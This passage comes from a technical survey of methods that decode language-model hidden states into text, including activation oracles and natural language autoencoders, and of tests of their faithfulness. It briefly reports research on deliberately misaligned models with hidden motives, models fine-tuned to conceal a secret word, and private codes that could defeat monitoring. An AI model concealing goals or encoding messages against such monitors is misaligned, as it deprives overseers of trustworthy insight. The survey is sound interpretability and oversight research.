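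Pan and colleagues give their decoder hidden states from layer 15 as inputs at layer 0. If these always included the instruction's states, the decoder could read off the instruction's words. The researchers therefore withhold those states in part of the training, so the decoder has to rely on traces of the instruction in the rest of the conversation. The training set has 16,732 examples.

*Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) expanded this to about a million examples. It added yes-or-no questions from seven classification datasets, such as whether a review is positive, and a task that needs no labels. In that task, the oracle receives the states of up to 20 neighboring tokens and has to write up to 20 tokens that came just before or after them. With the total fixed at 400,000 examples, devoting 60% to this task improved most results, so practice in recovering nearby text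 also helped with quite different questions.

The oracle adds each vector v to the state h of a placeholder token after its second layer:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

The added vector always has the same length as the placeholder's own state, which avoids the length mismatch that causes trouble in untrained patching.

One test used 20 versions of Gemma-2-9B, each fine-tuned to give hints about a secret word without ever writing it. The oracle had never received states from a fine-tuned model, yet it named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads hidden states. The secret was in the model's weights, not in the prompt, so copying the prompt could not have revealed it. Karvonen and colleagues also found that the oracle often guesses wrong without indicating uncertainty, because it wasn't trained to express it.

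Other researchers had more trouble with the published oracles. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that the oracles often gave answers too vague to be proved wrong, and confidently hallucinated when asked for specifics. Many apparent successes were "text inversion", in which the oracle recovers nearby text and paraphrases it. *Building Better Activation Oracles* reports that vagueness and hallucination fell modestly with training data that makes text inversion less useful.

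Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, tested a simpler preparation at Anthropic. They trained a model to reproduce up to 50 tokens that preceded a single hidden state, much as Rep2Text does, and then fine-tuned it on Pan's questions. This often worked about as well as preparation that needed more resources. But after two or three million training texts, the models on one test ignored the question and wrote out the preceding tokens instead.

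The same experiments showed that a question can influence the answer. Simple rewordings shifted scores by about ten points in either direction. When asked about a response to a request for help bypassing electronic locks, one oracle invented a story about memorable brand names.

### Natural language autoencoders

Anthropic's main method, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), works without a question about the hidden state. An NLA consists of two language models that both start as copies of the target model, the one under study. The verbalizer turns a hidden state into an English explanation, and the reconstructor turns the explanation back into a vector. This reverses the order in the autoencoders of Bowman or Pathak, which turn text into a vector and back into text.

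The verbalizer's prompt contains a placeholder and an instruction to describe a vector. The program replaces the placeholder's embedding with the hidden state. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rescale the state to a fixed length, roughly the 75th percentile of lengths at the layer it came from, which is much greater than the length of a normal token embedding. They suspect that such a long vector passes through the early layers almost unchanged and reaches later layers that can process it.

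The reconstructor keeps only the target model's layers up to the one under study, usually about two-thirds of the way up. It reads the explanation, and a learned affine map turns its last hidden state into the reconstruction. With AV for the verbalizer, AR for the reconstructor and all states h scaled to length 1, training minimizes

L = E‖h − AR(z)‖², where z is a text drawn from AV(h)

The paper reports quality as the fraction of variance explained:

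FVE = 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average hidden state. An FVE of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and a reconstructor that ignores the explanation and always returns h̄ scores 0. FVE is stricter than cosine similarity. If h̄ had length 0.8, for example, that same reconstructor would have an average cosine similarity of 0.8, and an FVE of 0.7 would correspond to a cosine similarity of about 0.95.

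The reconstructor's training is ordinary regression, because a small change in its weights changes its output smoothly. That doesn't work for the verbalizer. Its output is a series of discrete tokens drawn at random, and no gradient can pass from the reconstruction error back through a choice between "rabbit" and "mouse". The researchers therefore use reinforcement learning, with the negative error as the reward r. Training follows the gradient

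∇E[r] = E[r · ∇ log AV(z | h)]

which makes texts with a high reward more likely. For the open models, the verbalizer writes several explanations of each state, and training compares each reward with the group's average. If four explanations have errors of 0.10, 0.12, 0.12 and 0.14, the first becomes more likely and the last less likely.

The reward applies to the whole explanation, so training makes every sentence in the best of the four explanations more likely, including any false ones. Over many samples this should average out, unless a false sentence itself helps the reconstructor.

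### Keeping the text readable

The loss doesn't require z to be good English or to describe h. When both networks started as plain copies of the target model, the verbalizer wrote nonsense because it had never received a middle-layer state as an input embedding. Some early runs ended up producing garbled text even though the FVE kept rising.

The solution was to train the verbalizer and reconstructor on summaries before reinforcement learning. Claude Opus 4.5 was given texts cut off at random points and asked to list the features that a language model would use to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learned to write these lists from the hidden state at the cut, and the reconstructor learned to produce the hidden state from the list. This gave an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4, which reinforcement learning raised to between 0.6 and 0.8. For Gemma-3-27B, going from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and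 a half on 16 high-end processors.

Because of the warm start, the verbalizer also learned to write about a model's expectations from summaries that Opus had written from the text alone, without the hidden states. Phrases like "a rhyme is now required" began as Opus's guesses about what a language model would need. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. The verbalizer kept the summaries' style, with short paragraphs under topic headings, throughout training.

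Two degenerate solutions could still give a low error. In the first, the networks develop a private code, text that the reconstructor can decode regardless of its ordinary meaning. To test for this, the researchers changed the explanations and measured how much the FVE fell. Shuffling the bullet points, paraphrasing the text and translating it into French each lowered the FVE only slightly, and the drop didn't grow during training. Removing contradictions or shortening the text to two or three sentences lowered it substantially, but those changes also remove information.

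These tests would detect a code that depended on exact wording or order, but not a convention about content. If the verbalizer always mentioned a red door when a text concerned allergies, the reconstructor could learn the connection, and translating the description into French would not remove the door.

The other degenerate solution is to copy the input. Since the reconstructor starts as the lower layers of the target model, giving it the original text would nearly reproduce the hidden state. Explanations sometimes quote the input word for word. In most cases they can't reproduce all of it, because they have fewer than 500 tokens and the training texts were longer, but an explanation could copy a short input in full.

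### True and false claims about the input

NLA explanations contain many confabulations. To study them, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the verbalizer for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary text. They then used a smaller model, Haiku 4.5, to extract the explanations' claims about the input and check each one, though Haiku sometimes made mistakes.

Claims about themes were true more often than claims about specifics. For a text on Korean historical records, an explanation might correctly identify the Joseon dynasty but name a source that the text doesn't mention. Like this one, most false claims were still related to the text.

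True claims also recurred more often. The researchers ran the verbalizer on each text's last ten tokens and counted how many of the earlier explanations contained each claim from the final one. But neighboring hidden states come from almost the same context and could lead to the same mistake, so repetition isn't independent confirmation. Themes may also recur more than details simply because they are easier to repeat in different words.

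The researchers then deleted one claim at a time and measured the reconstruction error. Deleting a true claim raised the error more than deleting a false one, and deleting a false claim related to the text raised it more than deleting an unrelated false claim. A claim that names the wrong Joseon king, for example, still indicates which dynasty the text is about. Both differences held on average but with a lot of noise, so the change in error is a poor test of whether any single claim is true.

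The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat while the FVE rose, although training should gradually remove false claims if true ones help more. One plausible reason is that the verbalizer guesses, as the decoder did when it wrote "penicillin" for "cefaclor". When the verbalizer can detect only that the text names a king, a likely name helps if it is right and does little harm if it is wrong.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, recommends reading explanations for themes and looking for independent evidence before trusting them fully. The confabulation study supports this advice for claims about the input but didn't cover claims about the model's own processing.

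### Testing claims about the model

The carrot poem provides a causal test of such a claim. At the end of the first line, the explanation for Opus 4.6 mentioned a rabbit several times. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the explanation, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and took the difference between the resulting vectors:

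Δ = AR(edited) − AR(original)

They then added this direction to the model's hidden state at the line break, with a strength α:

h → h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

With a large enough α, the model stopped ending its second line with "rabbit" and most often ended it with "mouse" or "house". The edit succeeded only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the whole state with the reconstruction from the edited explanation did not change the rhyme in Opus 4.6.

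The result is good evidence that the reconstructor can turn words into directions that influence the model. It is weaker evidence that the model was planning "rabbit", because a vector made from a text full of mice might promote the word "mouse" anywhere. Another experiment avoids this problem. A prompt asked for an odd number but indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, and Opus usually gave an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and adding the resulting direction produced more odd answers than adding a random vector, even though the edit didn't mention odd numbers.

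Neither test validates a whole explanation. The explanation for the poem also contained the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which has no counterpart in the prompt.

Evidence from outside the model can also support a description. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. The explanations mentioned that language well before the model began to write in it, which made the researchers suspect that some training examples paired a translated question with an untranslated answer. They later found such examples in the training data, and these were the evidence for the cause. The explanations helped by suggesting where to look.

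In an auditing test, an AI investigator had to discover the hidden motive of a deliberately misaligned model. According to Anthropic, when the investigator had no access to the training data, it succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with an NLA and in less than 3% without one. The NLA's verbalizer started as a copy of the misaligned model, so some of the relevant knowledge may have come from its own weights.

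### Does better reconstruction bring more false claims?

In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, outside researchers Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) repeated the NLA training for three open models. As reconstruction improved, the share of claims that the input didn't support rose in all three, whereas Anthropic had found that it stayed roughly flat.

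The two results may not contradict each other. Anthropic counted claims that were verifiably false, whereas Lek and colleagues also counted claims that the input neither supported nor contradicted, which could include a correct guess about the next sentence. They also report correlations of 0.78 to 0.96 between FVE and a "confabulation index", but half of the index measures bad writing, which Anthropic also found to increase. Any two quantities that rise steadily during training will correlate strongly.

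They also tested the four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. They gave a separate language model only the NLA's explanation and had it answer questions about the input, such as its topic and grammar, and pick the input's true continuation from ten candidates.

| Target model | Questions answered correctly | Continuation identified | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Share of explanation they take up |
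|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4% | 98.0% | 92.6% | 74.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.7% | 96.6% | 83.1% | 67.5% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85.7% | 98.2% | 76.3% | 55.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7% | 99.0% | 76.4% | 56.9% |

An explanation can thus be very informative even if most of its claims are unsupported. One input gave the real name of the singer Jonn Hart as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation gave his name as Kristopher Ellis, then Scott Gellell, then Tracy Ellzell. All three are wrong, but they show that the text reveals someone's real name, and their endings come close to "Grizzell". Together, such guesses may help the reconstructor more than any one of them would. This may be partly why removing contradictions lowered the FVE in Anthropic's test.

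Training also made the explanations more specific. Lek and colleagues compared the explanations of nearly identical texts that had different answers, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". After the warm start, the right answer for a text was typically two to three times as probable with that text's own explanation as with the other text's. After a few hundred training updates, it was about three to eleven times as probable.

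Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a successful round trip shows that a text contains enough information to pick out the hidden state, but the text can still describe that state wrongly.

The loss also fails to reward some true information. For vectors of length 1, the lowest expected error after reading explanation z is

2 − 2‖μ(z)‖

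where μ(z) is the average of all the hidden states that z could describe. Suppose there are four equally likely states, pointing up, down, left and right. The explanation "it is horizontal" rules out two of them, but the average of left and right is zero, just like the average of all four. The error is 2 with or without the explanation, so training has no reason to favor it.

Lek and colleagues propose a different reward, Flow-NLA, in which the reconstructor receives the explanation and a noisy copy of the hidden state, and has to remove the noise. If the noisy copy points somewhere between up and right, the explanation "it is horizontal" is enough to work out that the original points right. In their three models, this reward kept most of the gain in usefulness and limited the growth of unsupported claims. Flow-NLA still doesn't reward truth directly, because a false claim can also make the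 noise easier to remove.

The verbalizer's starting point also affects its explanations. Chalnev independently developed a closely related method, Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles, at about the same time as Anthropic. Chalnev trains the verbalizer to answer Pan's questions and predict surrounding tokens before reconstruction training, instead of starting from Opus's summaries. Lek and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Zhang and Turner in which NLAs with different starting points reconstructed hidden states about equally well but differed in how plausible their claims were. Reconstruction accuracy therefore can't show which of two verbalizers is more truthful.

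### Artificial vectors, averages and questions beyond the text

An NLA is trained on the hidden states of real texts, but it will also describe other vectors. Lin and Chanin (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, gave Gemma's verbalizer the kind of concept directions that Pepper and colleagues used, and some of the descriptions were reasonable. But when they gave the reconstructor ordinary labels for these concepts, it almost always produced vectors very unlike the original directions. The reconstructor may depend on the verbalizer's style, or it may only be able to produce vectors that resemble hidden states.

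Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tried describing averages of neighboring hidden states, because describing every token of a long text takes too much computation. Mossing works at Anthropic and Bazzani took part in its fellowship program, so this isn't an outside test. They scaled each state to length 1 before averaging. How well the method worked depended on how widely the information was spread through the text. Secret words appeared mostly in explanations of states at the start of the model's answer, and longer averages recovered them less often. When a model had invented a result, by contrast, signs of the invention appeared throughout the passage, and longer averages revealed it more often until they extended beyond the passage. Including averages of up to 256 states in training helped recover secret words from long averages.

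They also reduced false claims by adding a reward for claims that a judge could verify in the text. Fifty training steps with this reward at the end improved accuracy substantially, with little loss elsewhere. Using it throughout training made the explanations vague and full of hedges. The judge could only check claims about the text, so the improvement doesn't necessarily extend to claims about the model.

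Longer training didn't always make explanations more useful. Results on all the tests improved during the first 100 steps. After that, explanations mentioned plausible methods for solving mathematics problems less often and became less helpful for dating a book excerpt, even though reconstruction kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that this information was replaced by details that helped the reconstructor more.

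Dating a book, estimating a blogger's age group and identifying an essay writer's native language were the three tasks in which the text didn't state the answer. Qwen3-8B was nearly always more accurate on them when it read NLA explanations of its own hidden states than when it read the text. Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, did far better from the text alone, so the text contained the evidence, but Qwen could not use it when asked directly.

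The results were weaker for questions about what the model would have done otherwise. In one test, Qwen answered a multiple-choice question that had a misleading mark next to a wrong option. The researchers could check the explanations by removing the mark and seeing whether the answer changed. Neither longer training nor changes to the method made the explanations better at showing whether the mark had caused the error. Bazzani and Mossing relate this to a 2026 study by Karvonen and others, in which NLAs and several other methods that read hidden states were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether an edit to the prompt would change a model's behavior. The hidden states may contain little information about such alternatives, since the model only has to process the prompt it was given.

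## Testing whether the text comes from the embedding or from the decoder

Suppose a decoder writes "allergic to penicillin" for the embedding of every hospital note. If 95% of the notes mention a penicillin allergy, the decoder is right 95% of the time without using the embeddings. Fluent or even correct output is therefore evidence about the decoder, and is evidence about the embedding only if it changes correctly when the embedding changes.

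Suppose a decoder makes a claim at rate h when the claim is true of the source and at rate f when it is false. By Bayes' rule, seeing the claim in the output multiplies the odds that it is true by h/f. For the penicillin decoder, both rates are 1, so its output leaves the odds unchanged.

Verbalizers raise a further problem because a correct answer may come from the input text, the target model's knowledge or the verbalizer's own knowledge. Li and colleagues test whether verbalizers convey privileged information, which they define as information that can be learned from a model's internal states but not from its inputs and outputs.

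### Answering from the text alone

The first test used six kinds of factual question, such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. One verbalizer, trained with the LatentQA method, received the hidden states of the whole input from one layer. Patchscopes received a single token's state and could try every insertion layer. For comparison, an ordinary copy of the same model received the input text and the question, but no vectors. These are the average accuracies:

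| What the answering model received | Llama-3.1-8B | Ministral-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states of the whole input (trained verbalizer) | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| One hidden state (Patchscopes) | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Only the input text | 0.64 | 0.68 |

The verbalizers never saw the input text, so they must have learned what it was about from the vectors. But the vectors didn't need to contain more than that, because a verbalizer that knows the text mentions the United States can supply "dollar" itself. The trained Llama verbalizer did beat the text-only model on athletes' sports (0.84 to 0.76) and positions (0.66 to 0.59). This may be partly because answers had to appear within 20 tokens and the verbalizer had been trained to answer briefly.

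The second experiment tested whether a verbalizer could work by recovering the text first. Li and colleagues trained inverters on 8.8 million web passages, used them to reconstruct the inputs from layer-15 states, and had an ordinary Llama model answer from the reconstructions. With the states of all tokens, this method averaged 0.64, the same as the trained verbalizer. With a single state, it averaged 0.31 using the better inverter, compared with 0.38 for Patchscopes. Patchscopes averaged only about 0.10 when limited to the same layer-15 state and one insertion layer. Li and colleagues say that inversion always does better when the verbalizers are also limited to layer 15, but in their results the trained verbalizer is still ahead on athletes' sports and positions.

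So a verbalizer could get most of these answers by reconstructing the text and applying its own knowledge. The experiment shows that these questions can't rule out this method, but it doesn't show that verbalizers use it.

*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He et al., 2026) turns the two-step control into a method. An inverter generates text from the last hidden state without seeing any question, and a separate frozen model then answers questions from that text. If an answer has the wrong date, a reader can check whether the date was already wrong in the inverter's text. On Llama-3.1-8B states, the method scored 0.61, compared with 0.49 for the best verbalizer that answers directly.

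That comparison somewhat favors the new method, because the same Qwen model provided both the training rewards and the final scores. The share of highly repetitive reconstructions also rose from 0.6% to 28% during reward training. The answering model also has its own knowledge, so a correct answer can include information that isn't in the reconstruction.

### Invented people and invented facts

To separate the target's knowledge from the verbalizer's, Li and colleagues fine-tuned target models on biographies of fictional people, each with a country of origin and five favorites, such as a food and a board game. The verbalizers had not seen the biographies. In the first version of the data, the facts fit the stereotypes that a name suggests. The second version shuffled them among the people, and the third used invented names and invented facts. The results for country of origin with Llama were:

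| Facts that the target had learned | Text only | Patchscopes | Trained verbalizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical for the name | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.72 |
| Shuffled | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Invented | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The score of 0.72 fell when the facts were shuffled so that they no longer fit the names. If the verbalizer had read the country from the target's states, shuffling should have made little difference, because the target trained on the shuffled facts in the same way. When the verbalizers were given states from the model trained on shuffled facts, their output matched the original, stereotypical facts better than the facts the target had learned.

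With invented facts, both verbalizers scored zero on all six attributes. Li and colleagues confirmed that the target model could answer questions about these people, but the facts may still have been hard to find in the states they extracted. In a larger version of the data with at most ten possible values per attribute, a linear classifier trained on the states scored only 0.18 to 0.38. The verbalizers also had to write made-up words they had never seen, which is harder than choosing among familiar ones.

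In the last experiment, by contrast, the verbalizers had learned the invented facts but the target had not. A verbalizer that reported only what the target had learned should have scored zero, but accuracy ranged from 0.12 to 0.50 across methods and attributes. The averages were 0.37 for Patchscopes and 0.27 for the trained verbalizer, slightly higher than the 0.35 and 0.24 they reached when the target had learned the facts too. Whether the target had learned the facts thus made no visible difference. Some of the correct answers were probably guesses from a short list of values, especially for Patchscopes with its many attempts, but the verbalizer had to have learned the list to guess from it.

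Li and colleagues note that they tested only models with about 8 billion parameters, mostly on question answering. They found similar trends in a few other tasks, but they leave open whether larger verbalizers are more faithful.

### Replies from the developers of verbalizers

*Activation Oracles* replied directly to an earlier version of this work. Because the original data wasn't public, Karvonen and colleagues built their own set of 100 fictional people with shuffled facts and asked their oracles about models that had learned those facts. The input was only "My name is" followed by the name. Accuracy on the open models rose from about 5% for an untrained verbalizer to about 14% for the full oracle, and was 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5.

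The oracles had never seen the facts, so the improvement is evidence that they read something from the target's states. The improvement was modest, and Karvonen and colleagues note that the targets' knowledge was fragile. The targets answered over 80% of open questions correctly but did little better than chance on yes-or-no questions about the same facts. The facts also involved familiar words, such as "pizza", so the result doesn't contradict the zero scores on invented words. The secret-word test is stronger evidence, because an oracle named a word that only the target's weights contained.

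Results on other tasks have been less favorable. In *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use* (2026), Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda gave a model logic and mathematics problems, some of which lacked necessary information. They found 54 neutral phrases, such as "No, because it's a", that occurred in the model's reasoning both with and without the missing information, so the hidden states came from identical tokens in different contexts. The oracle gave the same classification in 53 of 54 cases and never identified what was missing. They didn't check whether the hidden states contained that information, so the oracle may not be entirely responsible for the failure.

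*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) reports a text-only control on behavior that nobody had trained into the model. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 responses. After the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b", it did so in 1 of 30. From many such cases, they collected edits that changed a behavior's frequency by at least 50 percentage points and edits that changed it by at most 15. An AI predictor then had to tell the two groups apart.

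The predictor always saw the conversation, and its accuracy did not improve when it also had access to activation oracles, natural language autoencoders (NLAs) or another tool that labels features in hidden states. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behavior, but the NLA explicitly connected them for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered. So the descriptions may well have come from the vectors, but they added nothing to what the predictor could learn from the conversation.

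The comparison also depends on how strong the text-only reader is. In Bazzani and Mossing's tests, Qwen3-8B did better with NLA explanations than with the text, but Claude Opus 4.8 did better still with the text alone. To show that explanations contain something the text does not, a study would have to use the strongest available text-only reader as its baseline.

### Six checks and the failures they catch

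No single test separates a decoder's contribution from the vector's, but these six cover most of the ways in which a decoded text can mislead:

| Check | Failure it catches |
|---|---|
| Run the decoded text through the original model and measure the distance to the given vectors | Fluent text that doesn't match the vectors |
| Compare this distance with those of texts that differ in one detail | A match that is close enough for the topic but not for the detail |
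| Decode the same vectors several times | Details that the decoder fills in at random |
| Substitute the vectors of another text | Claims that the decoder makes whatever it receives |
| Ask the decoder without any vector, and ask a strong model that has only the input text | Answers from the decoder's own knowledge, or from the input |
| Ask about facts that only the target model knows | A verbalizer that recovers the input and supplies the rest itself |

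Re-encoding is most reliable when the original model does it. Vec2Text does this while it searches, and *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) uses it as a training reward. The system in that paper writes a text in which some token's hidden state points in nearly the same direction as the given vector. It subtracts the average hidden state first, because a large component shared by all states would otherwise make unrelated texts look similar. The cosine similarity was 0.80 for one attempt and 0.87 for the best of 64, compared with 0.60 for the closest match in 10 million tokens of web text. A cosine of 0.87 still leaves an angle of about 30 degrees, so the text produces a similar vector but is not necessarily the text the original vector came from.

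A description can't be re-encoded in this way, because the original model would produce the state it has when reading the description, not the state being described. NLAs use a trained reconstructor instead, which can rebuild the vector well even from a description that is wrong. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, replaced 1,517 specific claims in NLA explanations with false ones, one at a time. The reconstruction became noticeably worse for only about 2% of them. The share of claims that reflect the vector's content is probably higher, since the same kind of test detected a topic known to be in the vector only 28% of the time.

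In smaller models trained on artificial data, Dingeto also found private codes, which are false wording that the reconstructor had learned to rely on. A second reconstructor, trained separately, depended far less on this wording but still used the true claims. Anyone who re-encodes descriptions should therefore use a reconstructor that wasn't trained together with the verbalizer.

A distance also needs a scale. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) measures how far each prompt's state lies from its nearest neighbor among similar prompts, and warns that the growth of hidden states with depth distorts absolute distances. For a decoded text ŝ, a practical scale is its distance to its near misses, texts s′ that differ from ŝ in one name, number or other detail:

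R = ‖Embₗ(ŝ) − H‖ / min over s′ of ‖Embₗ(ŝ) − Embₗ(s′)‖

If R is below ½, then by the triangle inequality ŝ is closer to the given vectors H than any near miss in the list is. If R is larger, a near miss may fit better, so we have to measure the distance from each one to H.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) shows how much the choice of comparison can change a result. The test used an NLA's reconstructor to pick which of several explanations fit a hidden state. It picked the state's own explanation over those from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. When the alternatives were versions of the same explanation with one false claim, it picked correctly only 60.2% of the time, about one and a half standard errors above chance. Reworded explanations with the same meaning still fit well, so a private code doesn't explain the failure. However, the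 test assumed that the original explanations were true, and NLA explanations often contain false claims.

Decoding the same vector several times helps detect details that the vector does not determine. *Building Better Activation Oracles* reports that when oracles had to name a secret word, keeping only the answers on which at least eight of ten samples agreed raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3%, but left only 19.4% of the cases. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, found that agreement among twenty samples gave the best-calibrated confidence for free-text answers.

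Agreement among samples doesn't rule out other texts. *InversionView* (2024) treats the information in a vector as the set of all inputs whose vectors lie within a chosen distance of it, and notes that ordinary sampling usually misses part of this set. A decoder's answers can also be consistent but wrong. In the tests by Jakkli and colleagues, an oracle predicting the results of arithmetic problems kept answering "10" and "12", whether the right answer was 138 or −8,369.

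Substituting other vectors exposes words that the decoder tends to produce regardless of its input. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) generates explanations of models that each have a secret word, then counts how often each word appears in explanations of models with a different one. For Qwen2.5-7B, "book" appeared in 40% of such explanations. If twenty words were equally likely beforehand and an explanation always mentioned the right one, seeing "book" would raise the probability that it was the secret word from 5% to only about 12%.

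The choice of substitute vectors should depend on what is being tested. Vectors from an unrelated text, as with Rep2Text, may show only that the decoder uses the topic. Testing whether it uses a particular name requires two texts that differ only in that name.

The text-only check needs two versions because they catch different errors. One version removes the vector to show what the decoder would have written without it. When Jakkli and colleagues asked an oracle about subjects that Chinese models censor, its answers sometimes revealed more without hidden states than with them. The workshop version of their paper, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, recommends this test as a standard check. The other version of the check gives a strong model the input text to show whether the answer required hidden states.

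The last check should use facts that are neither in the input nor stored in the verbalizer's weights, but that it has the vocabulary to express. It also helps to confirm with a simple classifier that the vectors contain these facts. Otherwise, a score of zero could mean either that the verbalizer can't extract the facts or that the vectors don't contain them.

### An ordinary embedding sequence

Consider again the hospital note that ends with "she is allergic to penicillin", and suppose we have all its hidden states from layer 6 of GPT-2 small. For simplicity, let each of the note's twenty words be one token. A trained decoder returns the note with "ibuprofen" as the last word.

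When we re-encode this text, the first nineteen rows match, apart from rounding error, because the causal mask keeps the last word from affecting them. The twentieth row doesn't match. We then keep the first nineteen words and try the rest of the vocabulary in last place, which takes at most 50,256 trials. "Penicillin" gives a distance of, say, 0.0001, and the closest wrong word gives 12. Rounding error can't plausibly explain such a large gap, so we know the exact wording.

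It no longer matters how we arrived at "penicillin", because this test checks the word against the original model. Even a lucky guess would rightly pass. The other checks are unnecessary if we only want the text.

They become necessary if a verbalizer receives only the last state and answers "The patient is allergic to penicillin", which can't be re-encoded as the original note. Here we can compare the answers for the note's own state, for the state of the same note with "cefaclor" as the last word, and for no vector at all. Two invented sets of results show the difference:

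| What the verbalizer receives | First verbalizer: "penicillin" in 10 answers | Second verbalizer: "penicillin" in 10 answers |
|---|---|---|
| State of the penicillin note | 9 | 9 |
| State of the cefaclor note | 8 | 1 |
| No vector | 8 | 8 |

Both verbalizers would pass a check for agreement alone. For the first, h/f is 9/8, so its answer provides almost no evidence about the vector. For the second, h/f is 9, and the drop from 8 to 1 shows that the cefaclor state can override the verbalizer's usual guess. Neither result would show that the verbalizer can report the target model's knowledge, because the allergy is in the note.

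### A midpoint between two texts

Now let A and B be the embedding sequences of two texts of equal length, and let M = (A + B)/2. There is normally no text whose embedding sequence equals M. The distances to the two sources are

‖A − M‖ = ‖B − M‖ = ½‖A − B‖

so re-encoding can't favor either source. This holds at every layer, as long as we form the average at the layer where we measure the distance.

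If A is the penicillin note and B the cefaclor note, the first nineteen rows of M are the same as in both, and a search recovers those words exactly. The twentieth row is the midpoint between the rows for "penicillin" and "cefaclor", so the search can try the whole vocabulary without finding a match. The two drugs are equally close to the midpoint, and a third drug that appears in neither note may be closer. The failed search shows that something is wrong with the row, but large noise, a different version of the model or a mistake about the layer would also leave a distance. We should first run a known text through the same procedure and confirm that its distance is near zero.

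Two unlike texts usually fail to match at the first position. At layer 0, any text that takes either A's or B's token at each position is as far from M as A and B are, so all these combinations tie with the two sources. In deeper layers, each row also depends on the preceding words, so the combinations no longer tie, but A and B still do. The mismatch is harder to detect with a pooled embedding, because there are no separate rows to check. If the two sources have similar embeddings, a decoded text may come close enough to their midpoint to look like an ordinary imperfect recovery.

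The other checks need some adjustment for midpoints. Repeated decoding may return one source half the time and the other source the rest, which would be reasonable for a midpoint. Facts available only to the target don't help, because a midpoint has no original text to check them against.

The most useful check is to replace the source texts, preferably one at a time, and see how the output changes. Suppose a model decodes the midpoint between the embeddings of a problem about apples and a problem about a train, and writes about a boy who takes apples on a train. We then replace only the train problem with one about paint. If trains disappear from the output and paint appears, the second source was influencing the text. If the model still writes about trains, the train probably came from the decoder's own tendencies or from the prompt, and running the model on the prompt without any vectors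 would help to tell which.

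## What inversion shows about the contents of intermediate layers

Suppose a search has recovered the penicillin note exactly from its hidden states at layer 12. A natural argument leads from this success to a conclusion about the model:

1. A program can recover the text from the hidden states.
2. So the hidden states contain the text.
3. So the model represents everything in the text and can use it.

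The first premise can mean that only one text fits the states, or that someone has a way to find that text. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) uses the second, stricter meaning, counting a model as invertible only if a practical inverse exists. Either meaning is enough for the second step if "contain" means only that the states identify the text they came from. The third step needs evidence that inversion doesn't provide.

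### What it means for a state to contain a text

Mutual information, I(T; S), measures how many bits of uncertainty about T disappear when we learn S. Let S be a sentence, T the part of speech of one of its words, and R the sentence's hidden states. The network computes R from S, and computation can't add mutual information, so I(T; R) is at most I(T; S). If every sentence has its own hidden states, we could also compute S from R, so I(T; S) is at most I(T; R). Therefore

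I(T; R) = I(T; S)

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) uses this argument to show that BERT's hidden states contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. The same is true of layer 0, and of a network with random weights if different sentences always produce different states. So the fact that a trained model's layer 12 contains the text doesn't distinguish it from layer 0 or from such a random network.

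Researchers usually test for a property by training a classifier, called a probe, to predict it from hidden states. A perfect probe would be equally accurate on any states that identify the sentence, so Pimentel and colleagues conclude that we would learn about the language from it and nothing about the network. Real probes can miss information. The researchers compared BERT's states in eleven languages with fastText embeddings, which give each word one vector regardless of context. BERT's states also identify the word, so they can't contain less information about its part of speech. Yet the estimate of that information was lower for BERT in six of the languages, by 0.13 bits in Turkish, because the probes had too little training data to extract all of it.

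### A reversible scrambling

A layer can contain a fact without making it usable. As an invented example, suppose half the patients in a set of notes are allergic to penicillin and half arrived at night, and the two facts are unrelated. For each note, a layer stores one number for whether the patient arrived at night and another for whether exactly one of the two facts is true of the patient.

| Allergic | Arrived at night | First number | Second number |
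|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0 | 0 |
| no | yes | 1 | 1 |
| yes | no | 0 | 1 |
| yes | yes | 1 | 0 |

The four combinations give four different pairs, so the scrambling is reversible. But logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability, does no better with these numbers than without them. Its average loss is lowest when it predicts a 50% chance of an allergy for every note.

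Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define a measure that reflects this difference. They first choose a family V of predictors, such as all logistic regressions. The usable information in X about Y is then
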